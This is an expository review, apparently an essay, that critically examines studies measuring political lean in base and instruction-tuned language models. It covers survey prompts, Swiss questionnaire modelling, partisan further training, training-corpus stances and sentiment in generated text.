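In the heading of their chart, the team states that tuning, not pretraining (the first stage, which produces the base model), creates the partisan pattern. In the text, they claim more cautiously that tuning introduces the pattern or "substantially" amplifies it. The evidence for this weaker claim is much better. All three models moved left on both surveys relative to their own base versions.

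Llama fits the stronger claim poorly. Its base version was already 1.73 points left of zero in 2022, nearly two-thirds of the way to the tuned version's score. Tuning reduced the number of conservative answers from 12 to 8. In 2024 the base version's share was lower, at most about 40% of the tuned version's score. Llama has ten times as many parameters as Qwen, and the census experiments found weaker letter biases in larger models. A large base model may therefore show a lean in its questionnaire answers that a smaller one also has but can't show. One model is too few to establish this, but the pattern is what one would expect if tuning partly made an existing lean visible. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) also cites a study by Ceron and colleagues that found mostly left-leaning text in training data.

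The base scores may also depend on the prompt. The team's standard survey prompt begins by telling the model to pretend to be a US voter. They tried five other framings on their 43 deployed models and concluded that the results were broadly robust. When the team merely reworded the instruction, however, the tuned Falcon's answers had an average kappa of only 0.52 with its original answers, compared with 0.62 for the tuned Llama and 0.86 for the tuned Qwen. The team doesn't report this check for the base versions, although Faulborn and colleagues had found base models to be more sensitive than tuned ones. Agreement between two orders of "Support" and "Oppose" is little evidence that the answers would stay the same if the instruction changed.

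### Consistency, or the same score again

Aldahoul and colleagues also argue that tuning makes a model's opinions more coherent, because it lowers the variance of the model's coded answers. The variance fell from 0.97 to 0.67 for Falcon, from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama and from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen. The tuned values are near the 0.61 of strong partisans among real voters, while the median voter's variance was 0.79.

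With conservative answers scored +1 and liberal answers −1, the variance depends only on the average answer, m, and equals 1 − m². Falcon's base version gave 17 conservative and 24 liberal answers, so m is −7/41, or −0.17, and the variance is 0.97. The other five published variances follow from the counts in the same way. The tuned models gave about 80% liberal answers, so their variance would have fallen to around 0.6 whether or not their opinions had become more coherent.

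The team's second measure, which they apply to voters and deployed models, has much the same limitation. They fit a statistical model that estimates a respondent's position from a weighted total of the answers, and use the precision of that estimate to gauge inconsistency. Such a model gives two people who answer the same items and have the same weighted total the same position and precision, even if one person's answers are less consistent than the other's.

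An issue-by-issue breakdown would be more useful, and the team made one for the deployed models. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, the tuned Falcon scored 1.23 on abortion and −0.24 on government spending in 2022. If the base Falcon's 17 conservative answers also clustered by issue, that would suggest mixed views that cancel out. If they were scattered within each issue, that would suggest noise, and if they fell mainly on conservatively worded items, that would suggest agreement bias.

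### Asking the opposite question

Reversing what a question asks is a more direct way to detect a fixed preference for one answer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with disputes between countries, testing seven base models alongside their tuned versions, including Qwen 2.5 7B and the newer Gemma 4 8B. Because the questions are about geopolitics, the results don't place a model on a party-political scale.

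In one of their scenarios, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. They asked each model which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country should choose it for the first question and the other country for the second. The team converted the probabilities of the answers A and B to log-odds and averaged these over both orders of the countries, which cancels any fixed preference for one letter.

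Qwen's base version scored −0.15 on favouring China, which was not significantly different from zero. Its tuned version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The base version put 99.8% of its next-token probability on the two answers, A and B, so its neutral score was based on nearly all of the distribution. The base version of Mistral 7B put just 0.04% of its probability on A and B together, which makes its score nearly worthless as a measure of preference.

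Bladon and Bent call six of the seven base models "near-neutral". That describes Qwen well but overstates the neutrality of the group as a whole, whose scores went as low as −0.73. A model with that score would choose China over another country about a third of the time. The seventh model, the base version of GLM 4, scored −1.47, and the team suspects that its developer had already trained it on some instruction data.

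The study's use of opposite questions also protects the tuned models' results better than the base models'. The study kept 31 of 79 scenarios, those in which the preference changed sign between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. Half of the 42 combinations came from base models, and a scenario needed 30 sign changes to be kept. If all 21 tuned combinations changed sign, only nine of the 21 base combinations had to, and base models whose signs were random would supply 10.5 on average. The filter could therefore keep a scenario to which the base models had responded by chance.

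The spread of preferences between countries was between 2.4 and 8.9 percentage points in the six base models, and reached 33.6 points in the tuned models of the same families. The small spread in the base models makes it less likely that strong preferences for different countries had cancelled out in their scores for China, but it doesn't rule out preferences that the question format failed to bring out. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't distinguish tuning that installs a bias from tuning that makes an existing bias measurable.

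### Newer base models and party texts

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports Political Compass results labelled "base" for the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, but the label appears to mean a prompt without an assigned persona. The smallest Gemma it names is an instruction-tuned version. Its scores near the centre are therefore not readings of base models as Rozado and the CES comparison use the term.

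According to Lerner and Yvon, Labat and colleagues found in 2026 that they couldn't assess base models through surveys because the answers varied too much with the phrasing. This is consistent with the order agreement on the CES, because answers that stay the same when two words are swapped can still vary when the prompt is rephrased, which is a much larger change.

Lerner and Yvon themselves gave up on questions and measured how well models predict the words of real political parties. Their method needs no answer, so it works in the same way before and after tuning. They tested base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on party manifestos from 2018 onwards. For each text t they calculated

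bits per character = −log₂ P(t) / number of characters

P(t) is the probability the model gives to the whole text, so a lower figure means the text is easier for the model to predict. To combine ten languages, the study ranked five party families in each one, from 4 points for the family whose texts the model predicted best to 0 for the last. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2.

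| Party family | Average points, five base models | Average points, five tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socialist and other left | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 2.6 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The parties' scores on this measure differed widely in the base models, and tuning barely changed their order. The order doesn't follow a left-right scale, since conservatives rank second and the parties furthest to the left rank only around the middle. A text can also be hard to predict because of its style or because the training data contain little like it, and a model can predict a slogan well without being inclined to support it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama that moved a full point to the left on the 2022 survey gave social democrats 3.3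 points before tuning and 3.1 after, and nationalists 0.4 before and 0.6 after. Tuning changed which word it chose as an answer much more than which parties' language it predicted best.

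## A Swiss questionnaire with sixty answered questions as context, 2025

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) keeps the survey questions but first shows the model a real politician's answers to most of the questionnaire. The model then predicts that politician's next answer, a task the paper calls Questionnaire Modeling. With this context, base models answer "yes" or "no", and their scores change little when the question is reworded. But the larger of the paper's two Llama base models had a low bias score because it gave nearly everyone a probability close to 50%.

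### Asking without context

The team tested base and tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and only tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-3.5. When they asked the base models a political question directly, with an instruction to respond "yes" or "no", usually neither word was among the ten most likely next tokens. The team looked only at those ten, so they had no probabilities to rescale into a bias score. Their detailed results list a variation of 0.0 for the Llama base models on most of the direct questions. This reflects the lack of usable answers, though a reader could mistake it for perfect stability.

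The prompt may partly explain the failure. The team gave base and tuned models the same prompt, formatted as a chat with special markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models have presumably seen little text in this format. When Grief-Albert and colleagues used a plain interview transcript with no worked examples, base models gave usable replies about four times out of five. The failure therefore shows only that base models don't answer this prompt, not that they can't answer a direct question.

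The tuned models answered directly, but not reliably. The tuned 8B model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" when the team replaced one paraphrase of a statement ("Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures") with another that means the same.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, show that asking without context still failed for newer base models. They first gave more than thirty models ten items from the European Values Study, each with five options. Every item appeared in 5,760 versions, which combined 120 option orders, eight languages, three ways of ending the prompt, and letters or numbers as labels. They took the most likely label as the model's answer, so every prompt produced an answer. A model qualified for further study if its most common answer to an item made up, on average, more than 40% of its answers, twice the level of random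 choice. Seven models qualified, all of them instruction-tuned.

Labat and colleagues changed only the language and layout of the prompt and did not test paraphrases. Lerner and Yvon attribute the base models' failure in that study to the phrasing of the prompt, which makes the test sound harder than it was.

### Predicting a politician's next answer

Haller and colleagues used answers from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. They included only elected politicians because they assumed that this group represents the electorate better than the full set of candidates does. Of the 200 politicians elected to the National Council in 2023, 192 had filled in the questionnaire. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), candidates have to answer every question and generally can't change their answers after publication.

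For each politician, the prompt listed 60 questions on subjects such as pensions, asylum and nuclear power, each with that politician's "yes" or "no". It ended with one of seven statements about values, and the model had to supply the answer. The team then calculated

p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

bias = average of p over the politicians − share of politicians who agreed

If half the politicians agree with a statement and the model's predictions average 60%, the bias is +10 percentage points. A positive score means the model overestimates agreement with the statement, whatever its political leaning.

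Sixty answers from a socialist will probably push the prediction in the opposite direction to sixty from a conservative. The team averaged over nearly the whole chamber to keep the examples from tilting the result towards either side. Zero on this scale is the average position of Swiss parliamentarians, which may not be the political centre in other countries.

The team also measured personalisation accuracy, the share of politicians for whom the model gave the word matching their real answer a higher probability than the other word. Always choosing the more common answer to each statement would score 61.6% on average without using the 60 answers.

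### Low bias with poor predictions

The 70B base model and its tuned version had nearly the same average absolute bias, at 9.2 and 9.4 points. But the base model predicted only 54.5% of the answers correctly, below the majority baseline, while the tuned version predicted 83.9%.

The next table shows how they reached almost the same bias. The shares of "yes" follow from the published baselines and bias scores.

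| Statement | Politicians who agreed | Average prediction, base | Average prediction, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The innocent need not fear state security | 45% | 54% | 45% | 26.5% | 71.9% |
| Everyone benefits from a free market | 62% | 63% | 66% | 60.9% | 95.5% |
| The state should redistribute wealth | 48% | 51% | 53% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| A parent at home is best for a child | 30% | 51% | 3% | 22.0% | 70.1% |
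| Digitalisation offers more than it risks | 89% | 65% | 90% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Punishment matters more than reintegration | 49% | 46% | 30% | 24.1% | 83.9% |
| Protect the environment despite lower growth | 52% | 57% | 63% | 77.4% | 88.7% |

The base model's averages all lay between 46% and 65%. Its individual predictions were also close together, with a standard deviation of 9 points across all politicians and statements, compared with 41 for the tuned version. On five of the seven statements, between 45% and 62% of the politicians agreed, so a model that stays near 50% can't be far wrong on average. A model that gave everyone exactly 50% would have an average absolute bias of 11.6. The 70B base model did slightly better, and the 8B base model did slightly worse, at 12.8.

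The 70B base model's averages carry some information. They are highest for the two statements that most politicians accepted, and over the seven statements their correlation with the real shares of politicians who agreed is about 0.8. But the averages vary much too little between statements, rising by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in real agreement.

Haller and colleagues recognise that low accuracy and low bias can go together. In a footnote, they imagine a statement that half the respondents accept, and a model that gives 51% to the wrong answer for each of them. Its accuracy is zero, but its average prediction is about 50%, so its bias is close to zero. Their own results include a similar case on punishing criminals, where the 70B base model had a bias of only −2.9 points and predicted 24.1% of the politicians' answers correctly.

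Random guessing on an evenly split question would be right about half the time, so a model with 24% accuracy must have tended to predict "yes" for politicians who said "no", and vice versa. Both Llama base models did this on the statements about punishment and state security, which conservatives are more likely to agree with. On redistribution and the environment, where "yes" is the left-wing answer, both were right at least 77% of the time.

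The pattern would be explained if the model becomes likelier to write "yes" the more often it has just seen the word. By a rough count, "yes" is the left-wing answer to more than half of the 60 questions and the right-wing answer to about a third, so left-wing politicians probably said "yes" more often. The model would then predict their answers correctly on statements the left agrees with and incorrectly on statements the right agrees with, without relating their earlier answers to the new statement. This remains a guess, but the team published their data and code, so others could check whether the model predicts "yes" more often for politicians who gave more "yes" answers.

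The tuned 70B model did not show this reversal. It correctly predicted 83.9% of the answers on punishment, so it evidently used the content of the earlier answers. Tuning raised an 8B model's accuracy from 48.8% to 64.1%. Haller and colleagues call it surprising that tuning made models better at simulating the respondents.

OLMo's base version is the plainest failure. The team reports that it answered "no" in all 1,222 cases, which would be one for each pairing of politician and statement, excluding neutral answers. But it may not have answered "no" every time. On the environment, 48.0% of politicians disagreed, so a model that always said "no" would have been 48.0% accurate. OLMo's tuned version had exactly that accuracy, while the base version had 23.7%. The scoring rule counts a prediction as wrong when neither "yes" nor "no" is among the ten likeliest tokens, which probably happened for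 about half of the politicians who disagreed.

### When tuning appears to reverse a bias

The clearest reversal between base and tuned models came on the statement that a child does best when one parent stays at home. The 70B model's bias went from +21.0 before tuning to −26.5 after, and the 8B model's went from +17.7 to −28.9. The team describes the 70B model as overestimating agreement before tuning and underestimating it afterwards.

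That is correct by their definition, but it doesn't mean that the base models favoured stay-at-home parents. 30% of the politicians agreed, so a model that guessed at random would score +20. The 70B base model's average prediction was 51% and the 8B model's was 48%. Tuning therefore moved them from an almost even split to almost certain disagreement. The tuned models' accuracy of 70.1% is exactly the share of politicians who disagreed, which suggests that both models answered "no" for every politician.

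The 70B model's bias on digitalisation also changed sign, from −23.5 to +0.9, and in this case tuning brought the predictions close to the real answers. The result for state security is less clear, because the paper's discussion describes the tuned 70B model as strongly biased against this statement, while its results table gives a bias of 0.0.

To look for a political lean, Haller and colleagues labelled "yes" to each statement as liberal or conservative and plotted the scores on that axis. Only GPT-3.5 leaned consistently, mostly towards the liberal side, and none of the base models did. The team concludes that its scores may not generalise to political bias as a whole. The base models' lack of a consistent lean is only weak evidence that they are balanced. OLMo always answered "no", which is liberal on some statements and conservative on others, and predictions near 50% deviate from the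 public in a direction that depends on which side the majority takes.

The low bias also depends on averaging probabilities. The 70B base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55.2%, less than 2 points above the politicians' average agreement. But "yes" was the more likely word in 860 of the 1,222 cases, or 70%. Counting the more likely word as the answer would have put the model's agreement about 17 points above the politicians'.

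### Why sixty answers make the scores steadier

Haller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 50 paraphrases of each statement and measured the standard deviation of the bias score across them. The table gives the averages over the seven statements, in points.

| Model | Direct question | Random answers as context | Real answers as context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | no score | 5.2 | 4.6 |
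| Llama 3.1 70B, base | no score | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OLMo 7B, base | no score | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| OLMo 7B, tuned | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, tuned | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |

With sixty answered questions as context, the base models look much steadier across paraphrases than the tuned ones. OLMo's base version was the steadiest because it produced "no" for every question, however it was worded.

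The Llama base models' predictions vary less when statements are reworded partly because they vary less in general. Across the seven statements, the 70B base model's average predictions have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so rewording a statement moved the score more than half as much as switching to a different one. For the tuned version, the figures are 14.5 points for rewording and 27.7 for switching, a ratio of about a half, and the 8B models give similar ratios. Relative to how strongly they respond to different statements, the base models were no steadier than the tuned ones. The comparison is rough because the team ran the paraphrases on only a tenth of the politicians.

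The middle column comes from a control in which the team replaced the politicians' answers with random ones. In the base models, random answers made the scores nearly as stable as real answers did, so the stability did not come from information about a particular politician. Haller and colleagues suggest that the models learn patterns from the examples, such as which answers are allowed. Real answers brought a large improvement over random ones only in the biggest model, Llama 405B.

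They base this explanation on *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested 12 models, most of them base models, on 26 tasks such as judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 solved examples. Replacing the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing them with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points for most models that predicted the answer directly. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the models what kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from. The neutral worked examples in Rozado's second experiment may have helped his base models in the same way.

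Random and real answers gave similar stability but could lead to quite different bias scores. For the 70B base model, the bias on the environment changed sign. It was only +4.5 with real answers, so the change need not have been large, but the team reports substantial shifts in other cases. A researcher who had run only one of the two versions would have found a stable score and no sign that it depended on the examples.

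The order of the examples also affected the result. When the team shuffled them, the last one had a strong influence. In the main experiment, every prompt kept the questionnaire's order and ended with the same question about Swiss neutrality. Averaging over politicians can't remove an effect present in every prompt. Similarly, a fixed order of options in the census study would have left the letter bias in place. Removing a quarter to three-quarters of the examples appeared to shift the scores more than shuffling did. With a shorter context, OLMo's base version no longer always answered "no".

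### Imitation or a default lean

Questionnaire Modeling gives a model a higher score for following the respondent whose answers are in its context. An obvious objection is that this measures imitation, whereas people who ask if a base model is centrist usually want to know which way its answers lean when the prompt gives it no one to imitate.

A small model of the predictions shows how the two are related. Suppose that the language model has a default probability d of answering "yes", and that its prediction is a weighted average of this default and the respondent's real answer, with weight w on the real answer. If a share h of the respondents agrees, then

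bias = (1 − w) × (d − h)

The better the model imitates the answers in its context, the less its score reflects its default answers. In the table, half of the respondents agree with the statement.

| Default, d | Weight on the respondent, w | Prediction for those who agree | Prediction for those who disagree | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% | +30 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 98% | 8% | +3 |
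| 53% | 0 | 53% | 53% | +3 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A strong default combined with good imitation gives the same bias as a weak default with no imitation. The two cases differ in accuracy, since the model in the second row is right about everyone and the one in the third is right about half. Subtracting the prediction for those who disagree from the prediction for those who agree gives the weight w, and the formula then gives the default d. But this works poorly for the best imitators. At a weight of 0.9, the calculation multiplies any error in the bias by ten. The standard errors in the Swiss data are mostly between 3 and 4 points, so an estimate of the default could be off by 30 points or more.

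Across all models and statements, the team found that higher accuracy went with lower absolute bias (a correlation of −0.63). Llama 405B had the highest accuracy, at 88.8%, and the lowest average bias, at 5.0 points. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 65.8% and a bias of 30.8 points. The team speculates that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 not to follow earlier answers too closely, in order to prevent politically extreme replies. If so, this training partly explains its high bias score.

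Haller and colleagues anticipate the objection. They define bias relative to context, so a model that takes the same side of a polarised issue regardless of the examples is more biased than one that adapts. They doubt that a model has a single "inherent" bias that a direct question would reveal. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) lends this some support, arguing that audit scores may depend on who the model infers is asking, much as people answer differently depending on who interviews them. If so, even a question without examples has a context. This applies especially to a base model, which has no standing role as an assistant.

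The reply justifies their definition, but a low score still isn't evidence of centrism. They concede that large models with low scores may still be biased without context. Later work on Smartvote supports this possibility. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 75 of its questions directly to 66 language models and compared their answers with those of 184 National Council members. The models' answers placed them on the left, closest to the Social Democrats and the Greens, but on real Swiss referendums they were closest to two parties nearer the centre. Barmettler studied instruction-tuned models under different conditions, so his results aren't evidence about base models, but they show how far a reading can move when the questions and the context change.

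Barmettler also found two models that voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. He reads this as aversion to change. OLMo's base version showed the same pattern on the value statements, where it more clearly looks like a fixed preference for a word.

Predicting the missing answers may not require a language model. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) removed answers from Pew surveys and had models fill them in, with up to 100 similar respondents as examples. They then estimated how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology. When answers were removed completely at random, the examples reduced one model's typical error in these estimates from 0.064 to 0.036. A standard statistical method that does not use the meaning of the questions had an error of 0.038.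 Haller and colleagues compare accuracy only with a baseline that ignores the 60 answers. Comparing it with a statistical prediction from those answers would be a harder test of whether a model has learned how political opinions are related. The 70B base model would probably fail that test, since it fell short of the easier baseline.

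## Evidence of a lean from training data and generated text

In the experiments so far, researchers tested base models whose political leanings were unknown, so a score near zero could mean either that the model had no lean or that the test had missed it. Chemists handle this problem with a positive control, adding a known substance to a sample and checking that the test finds it. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did something similar by training two models further on partisan text and comparing their Political Compass scores before and after.

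The experiment is dated, since both of its models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, are from 2019. RoBERTa is a masked language model, which learns to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides, whereas a base model predicts the next token. Like a base model, though, RoBERTa hasn't been trained to please users.

### A planted lean

To get answers from the masked models, the team added "I [blank] with this statement" after each of the test's 62 statements and took the ten most likely words for the gap. They added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support", did the same for words such as "disagree" and "oppose", and rescaled the two sums. The larger sum decided the answer, and a gap of more than 30 points counted as strong agreement or disagreement. A 51 to 49 split in favor of agreement was therefore recorded as the same answer as a 64 to 36 split.

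The generative models, such as GPT-2, wrote ten replies to each statement. The team labelled the replies with BART-Large, the stance classifier that Faulborn and colleagues later found unreliable, and dropped labels with a confidence below 0.9. When the team checked 110 replies, 80 took a clear stance, and the classifier had labelled about 97% of those correctly. That figure leaves out the 30 unclear replies, some of which may have met the 0.9 threshold.

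The 14 models, which included tuned ones such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, landed in all four quarters of the chart. On average they were 2.97 points from zero on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic axis. If all statements count equally, random answers would typically land 0.9 points from zero on the social axis, which has 48 statements, and 1.6 on the economic axis, which has 14. The economic scores were closer to zero than random answers would usually be, so only the social scores suggest a lean.

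Even those could reflect agreement bias. The paper prints GPT-3 davinci's replies to only three statements, and the model agreed with all of them: that a one-party state has a significant advantage, that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, and that a company's only social responsibility is profit. A model that agrees with every statement would give the same replies to these three as a conservative would.

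For the further training, Feng and colleagues collected six similar-sized sets of text, with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing set each from news outlets and Reddit. Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. Most shifts were much smaller than the largest they report, in which left-wing Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

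The team tried seven prompts and six paraphrasing tools on four models and called the answers "moderately stable", but gave no figure to compare with the shifts. Röttger and colleagues' rewording of the prompt for Mistral 7B allows a rough comparison, though for a different model. The last row of the table gives the average difference between two test takers who answer at random, again weighting all statements equally.

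| Comparison | Social axis | Economic axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, after left-wing Reddit | 6.00 | not stated |
| RoBERTa, average change from Reddit text | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, average change from news text | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B chat, one small rewording | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Two random takers | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The average of 1.60 is presumably a net figure in which opposite shifts partly cancel, because the 6-point left-wing Reddit shift alone would bring an average of three absolute changes to at least 2.00. Typical shifts may therefore have been larger than the averages suggest, but only the 6-point shift clearly stands out from the noise. Left-wing and right-wing text tended to push the models in opposite directions. This is better evidence than the size of the shifts that the test registered the training, because a general change in how readily the models agreed would not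 have this effect.

The control mostly failed on the economic axis. When the team trained RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text, the model's economic score stayed close to the centre. The text may have contained too little about economics to teach the model a position, but the result shows that a model can be trained on a good deal of partisan text and still score near the economic centre on this test.

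The partisan versions of RoBERTa also differed when trained to detect hate speech, a task that involves no questionnaire. The version trained on left-wing Reddit did better than the one trained on right-wing Reddit on hate speech against Black people (89.8 to 88.0) and worse on hate speech against white people (85.1 to 86.9). The team describes a general pattern in which left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups. Hate speech against men was an exception, as the left-wing Reddit version did better there too (86.2 to 83.7).

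### Political stances in the training text

The text developers use to train an ordinary base model may contain a political lean, even though they don't put one there on purpose. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) measured the lean of publicly available training text, beginning with OLMo 2's. A 2026 revision of the paper covers OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B.

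The corpora are too large to read in full, so the team drew random samples, with every document equally likely to be chosen. The sample from OLMo 2's main corpus had about 300,000 documents. A language model classed 4.2% of them as left-leaning, 1.5% as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. In the revised paper, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the text used to train base models. In two datasets for tuning OLMo 3, the ratios are 6.3 and 4.5 to one.

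Classifier errors probably don't explain the imbalance. On news articles labelled by people, one of the two classifiers recognised 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, so it may have understated the surplus of left-leaning text. A count of documents from known news outlets is less convincing. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of OLMo 3's main corpus and right-leaning ones 0.20%, but the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets therefore supplied more than five times as much text in total, but only about one and a half times as much per outlet.

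Ceron and colleagues also classified documents as supporting or opposing eight policies. The table, calculated from their counts, gives the percentage in support among documents that took a side. Support for the first four policies and opposition to the last four count as left-wing.

| Policy | The Pile (Pythia) | RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Dolma (OLMo 2) | Tuning data (OLMo 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
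| Expanded welfare state | 68 | 68 | 77 | 92 |
| Open foreign policy | 59 | 61 | 62 | 86 |
| Environmental protection | 77 | 79 | 80 | 97 |
| Liberal society | 75 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Law and order | 42 | 43 | 42 | 31 |
| Liberal economic policy | 27 | 26 | 24 | 29 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 27 | 29 | 22 | 23 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 46 | 46 | 41 | 16 |

The left-wing side has the majority in every cell, so a base model that reproduced the balance of opinion in its training text would lean moderately left on most of these policies. This contradicts the idea, common in press accounts of Rozado's work, that base models score near the centre because their training text covers the political spectrum evenly.

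### How base models' stances compare

To measure the models' own stances, the team used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven EU countries. They presented each statement in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to each version, or more than half a million answers per model. The method comes from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, which counts a stance as reliable only if it holds when the prompt changes.

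The base models' stances were weak, even though the team formatted the prompts as text to continue. OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 each had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four. The stances still correlated with those in the training text, and the table gives the correlation for each base model over the eight policies.

| Base model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
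| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon 2 11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

OLMo 3's tuned versions had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with their tuning data. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model already existed before tuning. Pythia is the exception, which they attribute to its many invalid answers.

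Correlations like those of OLMo and Falcon are hard to get from noise. If the eight scores were random, a correlation of 0.88 or more would turn up about once in 500 tries. Noise in the scores also limits how high a correlation can go:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in the model's scores that is not noise)

If half of the variation between a model's eight scores were noise, even a perfect match with the training text would produce a correlation of only 0.71 on average. For a correlation of 0.92, at least 85% of the variation has to be signal. With only eight policies, this estimate is imprecise, and the lower end of OLMo's interval would require just 38%.

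Random answers don't necessarily lower the correlation, however. If 80% of a model's answers are random, a stance of +0.6 shrinks to +0.12 and one of −0.4 to −0.08. All the stances shrink by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same, apart from chance variation, which largely averages out over so many answers. A base model can score close to zero on every policy while its stances still correlate strongly with those in its training text. A test that reports only the model's average position would not show this correlation.

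OLMo 3's correlation of 0.92 is good evidence of a general lean to the left, but it doesn't show that the model absorbed the balance of opinion policy by policy. A model that took the left-wing side on all eight policies with exactly the same strength would have a correlation of 0.93 with the training text, by the counts for Dolma in OLMo 2. The correlation also doesn't identify the source of the lean. The corpora's stances have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model trained on one of them would match the others almost as well. The team says that its correlations don't establish a cause.

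Agreement bias is the most serious alternative explanation. A questionnaire can word its items so that agreement is usually left-wing, for instance by proposing that the government spend more on something. The Swiss questionnaire that Haller and colleagues used seems to have this imbalance. If the 239 statements have it too, a habit of agreeing could produce a left-wing pattern without any political content, including OLMo and Falcon's general opposition to liberal economics, restrictive finance and restrictive migration. The share of statements for which a base model agrees with both the original and its negation would measure this habit and be worth publishing beside the correlation.

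If one language model with a left-wing lean classified both the documents and the replies, its errors would push both in the same direction, which could also create a match. This is less of a worry for the documents, because the stance classifier averaged 0.77 precision and 0.88 recall on hand-labelled examples. But nobody has shown that a classifier labels a base model's rambling replies as accurately as it labels finished articles.

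### Proposals and sentiment in generated text

Researchers can also measure political lean in longer generated text, without a questionnaire. In his 2025 study, Rozado asked six base models and 20 chatbots for policy proposals on 27 American topics and for comments on 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists. GPT-4o-mini, itself a chatbot, labelled each proposal as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and each comment as positive, neutral or negative. The base models' proposals mostly leaned left, and their comments were more positive about left-wing figures, but both tendencies were weaker than in the chatbots.

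Rozado's *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* scored sentiment from −1 to +1, and his summary of the study gives figures for base models. The gap in the table is the score for the left minus the score for the right.

| Subject | Base models, left / right | Gap | Chatbots, left / right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political parties | +0.09 / −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71 / +0.15 | 0.56 |
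| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21 / −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79 / +0.24 | 0.55 |
| Far left and far right | −0.18 / −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06 / −0.77 | 0.83 |

The base models favoured the left in all three comparisons, and their gaps were about a quarter to a half the size of the chatbots'. The summary gives no margins of error, which would help in judging a gap as small as the 0.13 for parties.

Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherent text, which adds noise. Noise should mostly shrink a gap, so the base models' real lean could be larger than the table suggests. But noise can't explain the whole difference between the base models and the chatbots. If a base model's text expressed the same attitudes as a chatbot's, diluted with neutral nonsense, its sentiment towards right-wing parties would fall from +0.15 towards zero but not below it. The base models' scores for right-wing parties and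 ideologies are slightly negative, and so is their score for the far left, which the chatbots treat as roughly neutral. Tuning evidently widened the gap and also made the models more positive about most subjects.

GPT-4o-mini may have contributed to the lean, because an annotator with a left-wing bias could label muddled passages as left-wing. One measure in the American study needs no annotator. Rozado compared how often the models' text contained 2,000 two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "tax increases" for Republicans. The base models' language was slightly closer to the Democrats'. The method's results for 48 news outlets agreed well with independent ratings of their bias (a correlation of 0.80). However, he notes that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would make ordinary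 text look mildly Democratic. The annotator and the phrase list have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

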